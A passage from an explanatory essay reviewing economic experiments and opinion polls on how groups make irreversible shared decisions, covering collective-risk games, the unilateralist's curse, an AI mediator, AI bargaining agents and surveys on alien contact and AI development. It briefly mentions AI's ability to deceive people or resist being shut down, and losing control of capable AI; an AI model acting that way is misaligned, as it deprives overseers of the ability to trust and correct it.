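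Other experiments have tested other ways to protect later groups. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) let members of a generation punish one another. Without punishment, groups seldom contributed enough for those who came after them, and punishment only partly solved the problem. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which one member of each three-person group spoke for future people. These groups made more sustainable choices, although the representative was outnumbered. This supports giving future people a voice even if they don't get a majority of the votes.

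People also cooperate more if they may be around to benefit. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (2021), Chang, Kristensen and colleagues gave some participants a 50% chance of receiving the resource themselves in the next generation. This increased cooperation, except when participants also heard recordings of people chatting. The researchers suspect the sound made the group seem larger and participants' own chance of benefiting seem smaller. People who expect medicine to give them centuries of life might therefore take better care of the future, though the effect may be weaker in a world of billions of people.

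### When the whole group must reach a target

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether groups would pay to prevent a shared disaster. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes their game. Six players each start with €40 and can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the money they haven't contributed. If it doesn't, they all lose their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

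At a risk of 90%, paying is clearly worthwhile for the group. If everyone gives €20, each player is certain to keep €20, but if nobody gives anything, each keeps €4 on average. Yet only about half the groups reached the target. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, most groups across the experiment missed it by a small margin. A narrow miss is the worst way to fail, because the players have given up much of their money and may still lose the rest.

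*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected, even when the players came from different cultures. Committed free riders didn't change their behavior, but a group can still reach the target if the others contribute more.

*Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* tested student volunteers in a similar game and supports cooperation at several levels over relying on global agreement alone. Smaller agreements are better suited to problems like pollution, where efforts add up, than to keeping silent toward other civilizations, because any one transmitter can break the silence.

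### Not knowing where the danger begins

Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that players who knew where the danger began almost always avoided it. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger began.

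For example, suppose ten players will each lose 50 points if the group contributes less than 100. If the others have already given 90, the last player can save 50 points by giving 10. Giving 10 is still worthwhile if the loss is equally likely to be 20 or 80 points, because the average loss is the same.

If the required total could be anywhere between 0 and 200, one more point from any player reduces the chance of disaster by half a percentage point. That is worth 2.5 points to the whole group but only 0.25 to the player who gives it, so each player does better by giving nothing. If the required total is between 90 and 110, one more point within that range reduces the chance of disaster by five percentage points, which is worth 2.5 points to the giver alone. In this example, players have a selfish reason to contribute only if the range is narrower than 50 points.

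In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line of this kind, and their experiment strongly supported the prediction. Small changes in uncertainty near the line had large effects on behavior.

This is bad news for a common limit on AI, because nobody knows how capable AI can become before people lose control of it. It also suggests that research to locate the danger point more precisely could do more for cooperation than further evidence that the disaster would be terrible. Still, groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

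### Tests of the unilateralist's curse

In the games so far, players knew what would help the group, but many preferred to keep their money. The unilateralist's curse can arise even if everyone has the same goal. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments on the curse with 1,518 people. Some were laypeople playing games for money. Others were elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, who said what they would do in imagined situations.

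In one of the games, which Baldava describes in the computer simulation *Unilateralist*, a reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses B. Each player receives a private hint that has between a 51% and 100% chance of being correct.

A player might choose B whenever the hint points there, however weak it is. Or all players could choose B only if the hint is stronger than some threshold. The table shows about how often the group would find the reward if everyone followed every hint, and if everyone used the best common threshold.

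| Number of players | Follow every hint | Best threshold | Success with that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 62% | 82% | 86% |
| 20 | 50% | 93% | 93% |

If twenty players all follow every hint, the group does no better than a coin toss, because somebody almost always chooses B. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that fully rational players with a common goal wouldn't behave this way, since each would take into account what the others might know.

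Real people only partly made this correction. Lewis and colleagues found that participants often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better, even though others might know more. Participants also sometimes held back when acting looked worthwhile, because they didn't want to be solely responsible for a bad outcome. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. Fear of responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

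That exception is somewhat reassuring while only a few governments or companies can launch probes or build the most advanced AI, but it will become less reassuring as more parties gain the ability. Relying on AI advisers could also weaken this restraint, because a party might feel less responsible for an act that its AI recommended.

### Majorities that decide too soon

Groups can also act too soon when they decide together. Suppose three players can divide 60 points today or wait and divide 80 tomorrow, and any two of them can decide. Two players could take 30 each today. If they wait, each has a two-in-three chance of being in tomorrow's winning pair and getting 40, or about 27 on average. They would rather decide today, even though the group would gain by waiting. If all three must agree and they divide the points equally, each gets 20 today or about 27 tomorrow, so they wait.

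Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2023), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, tested a more complex version. As the theory predicts, majority rule could lead groups to agree too early, while unanimity did not. But behavior under majority rule differed considerably from the exact predictions, because players shared more equally than expected and so had less reason to fear being left out of later deals.

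A majority that expects to lose power might divide the galaxies now, even if humanity as a whole would gain by waiting. This is an argument for requiring more than a bare majority to divide them. Groups may be able to choose a suitable threshold themselves. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own voting rules and obtained results consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's theory of how large a majority to require.

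### An AI that looks for common ground

In most of these games, players either wanted money or wanted to find the right answer. People who disagree about political questions may need to talk first. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator for this purpose. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people would reach agreement if they could discuss a question rationally and under ideal conditions. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments, usually in groups of five. The process has four steps:

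1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system treats these predictions as ballots in a simulated election.
3. The members rank the best drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members rank those too.

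To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to write a statement for the others. The writers had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but they weren't professional mediators. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarizing the opinions fairly or including the minority's view. The human mediators didn't get to revise their statements after criticism, so the experiment doesn't show whether they or the AI would have written the better final statement.

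In three sets of experiments, participants preferred the AI's revised statements to its initial ones 64–68% of the time. The initial statements weighted minority opinions roughly in proportion to their share of participants. The revised statements gave those opinions a weight of 36%, although minorities made up 29% of participants on average.

The discussions also changed some people's views. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a five-person group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, which is roughly what would happen if one person in every five groups joined the majority. In one set, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't increase when participants only read one another's opinions, but it increased by a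 similar amount in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so mediation itself may have caused the change.

Tessler and colleagues also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. After the discussions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. But opinions on Brexit, which many people had probably formed long before, didn't change.

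### A statement everyone can sign

These results are impressive for a system that writes a statement in seconds, but a group can agree on a statement without settling what to do. If three members want to signal a nearby star and two want silence, all five might sign a statement saying that contact could bring great benefits and serious dangers, and that people should listen carefully first. Someone would still have to decide whether to transmit. Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse a statement because they consider the process fair, even if they still disagree.

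The system also depends on what participants already believe. It doesn't check facts, and the virtual assembly heard no experts. That might be acceptable when the question is the voting age, but few people have a well-informed opinion about how distant civilizations would react. An AI could easily combine five confused opinions into one persuasive statement.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up essay, raises problems with the simulated election. Participants can't easily tell how the AI reached its result, so they may trust it less. If the AI is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write nonstandard English, those people in effect have less influence. The essay suggests monitoring the predictions and building principles of fairness into the system.

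Someone also has to choose how the AI combines people's preferences, and using an AI may make that choice harder to see. Suppose five members would rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and would all rate another 6. The first has the higher average, but the second is better for the least satisfied member. The essay describes an earlier version of the system that tried both approaches. A rule that protects the least satisfied member also rewards anyone who exaggerates their dissatisfaction.

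Another objection is that good discussion does more than produce a text. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* praises the experiments but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships on which democracy depends. Members of these groups wrote privately to a machine and never had to face one another. This may help shy people contribute, but people on the losing side of a major decision might accept it more readily if the winners had listened to them in person.

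### When one side has the better negotiator

AI can also bargain for people directly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran in December 2025 among 69 of its employees, who each had $100 to spend. An AI model interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them. In the market whose deals people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

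Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of them, each participant had an equal chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The participants didn't know which model they had.

| | Estimated effect of having the stronger model |
|---|---|
| Number of deals completed | About 2 more |
| Price received when selling | $2.68 higher |
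| Price paid when buying | $2.45 lower |

The average price was about $20, so the stronger agent gained its user 12–13% on a typical deal. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues had also found an advantage for larger models, while Imas, Lee and Misra had found that instructions can matter.

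The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's when they compared them without knowing which was which. With so few people, this difference could easily be chance, but it could also reflect a real preference too weak to detect. Many people may not notice when they have a worse negotiator, but the experiment doesn't prove that they can't.

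Capable AI may not make bargaining fair, because two parties can each have a faithful agent and still get very different terms if one agent is better. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument assumes that people's AI is as capable as their rivals', but parties might not discover a difference until they had signed away their galaxies. They could agree to use the same model, though this would help less if one side could run it for much longer.

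Faithful agents may also misunderstand what their users want. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. He could easily sell the spare, but if an agent misunderstood its user after a ten-minute interview and approved a space launch, nobody could undo the launch.

### Small stakes and second chances

How people would behave if the stakes were much larger is hard to predict. Hauser and colleagues cite earlier research in which online players behaved much like laboratory players with about ten times as much at stake. But in their own game, people protected the pool less often when restraint cost more, while in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, high stakes could make people more careful. The larger stakes of a real decision could therefore make people either more or less careful, and a comparison between $1 and $10 is weak evidence of what they would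 do for a galaxy or to prevent extinction.

Most of the games were also short. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* discusses two longer Spanish experiments, in which groups of six played a collective-risk game once a day for 28 days. Each player received 100 points a day, and the group had to give up 300 points in total to avoid the risk of losing the rest. A group that failed lost only that day's points and could try again the next day, whereas people deciding whether to launch superintelligence may not get a second try.

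In the game Hauser and colleagues designed, an exhausted pool never refilled, so the damage was permanent. The players who emptied it were not around to suffer the consequences, which is realistic for some decisions about distant galaxies but not for a dangerous AI that could kill everyone alive. Also, if half of a hundred groups fail, experimenters can learn by comparing them with the rest, but humanity would be a single group with no others to compare it with.

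Group size is another difficulty. Earlier experiments showed that small groups benefit from being allowed to create their own institutions, but Detemple and Kosfeld point out in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* that real groups are usually much larger. They found that larger groups have more trouble forming such institutions, so a rule that works for five strangers may never be adopted by 8 billion people.

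Finally, players who were outvoted in Hauser and colleagues' study could not resist the result, and they lost perhaps 50 cents. An experiment could come closer to the real problem by letting the losing side break the agreement at some loss to itself. Researchers could then see which voting rules the losers follow even when they could get their way by breaking them. But nobody can ethically give volunteers the power to make an irreversible decision for humanity, so experiments can't show what people would do with that power.

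## What people say in surveys

Pollsters can ask people which outcome they want and who they think should choose it, though they can't give anyone the power to decide for humanity. The two answers may conflict. For example, someone may want to reply to an alien message and still think that astronomers, a parliament or the whole world should decide.

### Replying to aliens

Hatfield and Trueblood, in *SETI and Democracy*, describe a survey that covered both questions. In September 2019, the polling company Survation asked roughly 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine that scientists had received an unambiguous message from a distant planet, and then to choose how humanity should decide how to respond.

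| Preferred method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A team of scientists | 39% |
| Elected representatives | 15% |
| A planet-wide referendum | 11% |
| A citizens' assembly of randomly selected adults | 11% |
| Don't know | 23% |

Scientists were the most popular choice, but the three methods that rely on the public or its representatives got 37% between them.

Survation also asked how people would vote in a planet-wide referendum on replying. It found that 56% would vote to make contact, 13% would vote against, 10% wouldn't vote and 21% didn't know. Only one person in nine would have chosen to hold such a referendum.

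Hatfield and Trueblood say the answers were largely unrelated to people's backgrounds, but 65% of men would vote for contact, compared with 47% of women. Nearly all of this gap exists because more women than men didn't know or wouldn't vote. Among people who took a side, 81% of men and 81% of women favored contact.

The survey covered only the UK, at what Hatfield and Trueblood call an exceptional time for its democracy, when Parliament was fighting over Brexit. They also warn that it separated the options artificially, since the people they asked in person mostly wanted a mixture. Some proposed flipping a coin, or leaving the decision to children, the Queen or the broadcaster David Attenborough. Hatfield and Trueblood recommend a team of scientists from different parts of the world, consulting the public through polls and citizens' assemblies. This is close to what people asked for, but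 it doesn't settle who decides if the scientists and the assemblies disagree.

Anton, Bohlander and Elliott (2025), in *The global survey "Contact with Extraterrestrial Intelligence"*, collected 6,515 usable answers from volunteers in 88 countries. Three-quarters of the respondents were men, more than half lived in Germany, and 35% said they had seen what they thought was a UFO. When CBS News (2026) put almost the same question to a representative sample of 2,023 American adults, 17% said they had. As Anton and colleagues acknowledge, their results therefore don't represent world opinion.

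Their survey's format is still useful because people rated each possible decision-maker separately. 69% wanted scientific associations to decide whether to reply to a signal, 60% wanted a global referendum, 46% wanted international organizations such as the United Nations, and 26% wanted national governments. Many people may therefore accept a referendum even if it isn't their first choice, which matters for a decision everyone has to live with. However, part of the difference from the British results must come from the unusual sample.

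When Anton and colleagues also asked whether humans should send messages even if these disclose Earth's location, 48% said yes and 35% said no. Opposition was much higher than the 13% in Britain, but the British question was about replying and didn't mention the danger.

### How fast AI should develop

Polls on the pace of AI are far more common, and most of the recent ones are American. Their sponsors have different interests. News organizations commissioned the polls reported in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), *Americans to business* (Axios, 2025) and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025). *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey made with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants America to stay ahead in technology. Campaigners for limits on AI published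 *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

| Source | Who answered | Slower or more careful | Faster, or against limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | US adults, 2026 | AI is developing too fast: 64% | Too slow: 8% |
| Axios | Americans, 2025 | Develop it slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs come later: 77% | Develop it quickly, despite mistakes: 23% |
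| Balara | 1,001 registered US voters, December 2025 | Take a careful approach to manage risks: about 80% | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China: about 20% |
| Vigers and Lall | US adults | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly: 80% | Go as fast as possible, even with fewer rules: 9% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | No superhuman AI until it is provably safe, or ever: 64% | As quickly as possible: 5% |
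| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Americans | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it: 69% agree | Disagree: 9% |

The campaigners' figures are no higher than the others, and a group devoted to American competitiveness got the highest figure. So the preference for caution doesn't seem to come from biased sponsors. But the campaigners asked about a ban, which is a stronger measure, and support for a ban depends much more on the wording.

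In 2023, 63% of voters polled for the AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. In June 2026, the same group surveyed 1,007 likely voters and paired most options with the strongest objection to each. This time, voters preferred required safeguards to either a ban or no regulation, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, similarly reports that very few Americans want to stop AI completely and most would rather slow it down.

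People also agree easily when they can approve of several policies at once, even ones a government couldn't carry out together. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause. Bryson Gillette's full report on the poll, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that regulating AI like ordinary software ranked above the pause.

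Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides the 64% of adults who oppose superhuman AI under present conditions into 30% who say nobody should ever develop it and 34% who would allow it after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. The two groups can campaign together today, but if convincing proof of safety arrived, the 34% would join the 16% who already accept development. Half of the public would then be in favor, with 30% still opposed.

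Many people's preferences also depend on what China does. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, almost as many as wanted to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly. CBS News found that most Americans want to slow AI down and also think their country must develop it faster than China. The United States could do both if China slowed down too. But asking people whether AI is moving too fast doesn't show whether they would have the United States slow down alone or only together with China.

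### Who should decide about AI

Americans agree much less about who should oversee AI. Balara reports that 28% of voters would choose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about a tenth want no regulation. The poll did not include an international body as an option. Bryson Gillette's survey did, and international scientific organizations came first, with national regulators a close second.

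More people support a government role when they can choose more than one answer or are given different options. In the Gallup survey, 54% said the US government should write the rules, and 53% said companies should write shared rules. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, found that 52% favored the federal government taking the lead.

People's choice of decision-maker may also depend on the outcome they want. According to Bryson Gillette, those who accepted the development of superhuman AI under present conditions thought technology companies should decide how to develop it, while those with an ambiguous position preferred national regulators. Like companies and governments, people may therefore find it no easier to agree on a procedure than on the pace.

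The AI Policy Institute asked voters what the default should be when there are no federal AI rules. Half would let American states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% would bar states from acting. Most voters, then, don't want a lack of national agreement to leave AI without rules.

Few Americans would let AI make an important decision on its own. In the Gallup survey, 2% fully trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions and 29% trusted it somewhat. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let it make final decisions on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. An AI that reflected on humanity's behalf would face the same distrust, at least at first, although trust is higher among people who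 use AI.

### Settling space

Polls provide very little evidence about people's views on expansion beyond the solar system. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 56% of Americans called space exploration and colonization a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 19% called it a bad one. That shows some enthusiasm for space, but respondents were judging reasons to develop AI, and someone who likes the idea of a town on Mars may have no opinion about sending probes to other galaxies.

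People are also less enthusiastic about space expansion when it has to compete with other aims. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 11% of Americans said that sending astronauts to Mars should be a top priority for NASA, while 60% said the same of watching for asteroids that might hit the Earth. Neither poll covered when settlement should begin, how to divide what settlers reach, or who should make the rules.

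### Asking the rest of the world

People in the United States and Britain make up about 5% of the world's population, and attitudes elsewhere can be quite different. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries about the growing use of AI. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, but only 16% of South Koreans were. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. The United States and China are the two countries most able to set a common pace, but they may therefore have trouble persuading others to accept it.

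A citizens' assembly can include people from many countries and give them time to learn. The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people online for about eleven weeks to discuss climate change. Its organizers used a lottery to pick places around the world, with better odds for more populous places, and then chose members who together resembled the world's population in sex, age, education and other ways. The members first presented their declaration at that year's UN climate conference. It called for stronger enforcement of the Paris Agreement and for making severe environmental destruction a crime, but no government had promised to follow it.

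Companies have tried something similar with AI. In 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford University organized discussions among about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The participants considered how AI chatbots should behave, not who should control the pace of AI, and Meta was free to ignore their advice.

An assembly of 100 is also very small for the world. If seats are proportional to population, a country of 10 million people has only about a 12% chance of getting even one member. A government unhappy with the result could easily object that none of its citizens took part.

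### Opinions that might change

Many people answer these questions without having thought about them before. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), which explains an issue to respondents before asking for their opinion, found that 35% of Americans had read or heard little or nothing about concerns about AI. Discussion can change views substantially. In the British virtual assembly, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose by 15 points. A shift that large in opinion about aliens could turn a clear majority for contact into a minority.

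People who know more about AI are more cautious or less cautious about developing it, depending on how knowledge is measured, so their views don't clearly show where everyone else's opinion would end up. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 72% of high scorers opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of low scorers. But some correct answers concerned AI's ability to deceive people or resist being shut down, so the test partly measured whether someone had heard about the dangers. Among people who described themselves as advanced or expert, an unusually high share, 46%, favored unrestricted development.

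American adults also disagree about whether policy debates about AI should focus more on science (57%) or on the public's values (42%), according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026). The preference for scientists in the British survey may come from the same emphasis on science. That emphasis makes more sense for estimating a danger than for deciding whether to accept it.

### How much people care, and whether they would accept losing

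Most polls count a mild preference the same as a desperate one. Suppose 100 people vote as the British respondents said they would, and contact is worth 1 to each of the 56 in favor and −10 to each of the 13 against. The total is

56 − 130 = −74,

so the group as a whole would lose from a decision that won by more than four to one. Some surveys let people say that they strongly agree or disagree, but one person's "strongly" may be another's "somewhat", and exaggerating costs nothing.

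Survation also didn't ask whether people would accept a decision they had opposed. This matters because opposition can continue long after a vote. Nearly three years after Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, a petition to cancel the result had gathered about 6 million signatures. Although leave voters had won that referendum, they were barely more likely than remain voters to choose a planet-wide referendum in the alien survey, at 10% and 8%.

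Pollsters could ask people directly whether, if the world voted against them, they would obey, protest or support someone who transmitted anyway. But a promise to accept defeat would be weak evidence, because the people making it wouldn't yet have lost anything.
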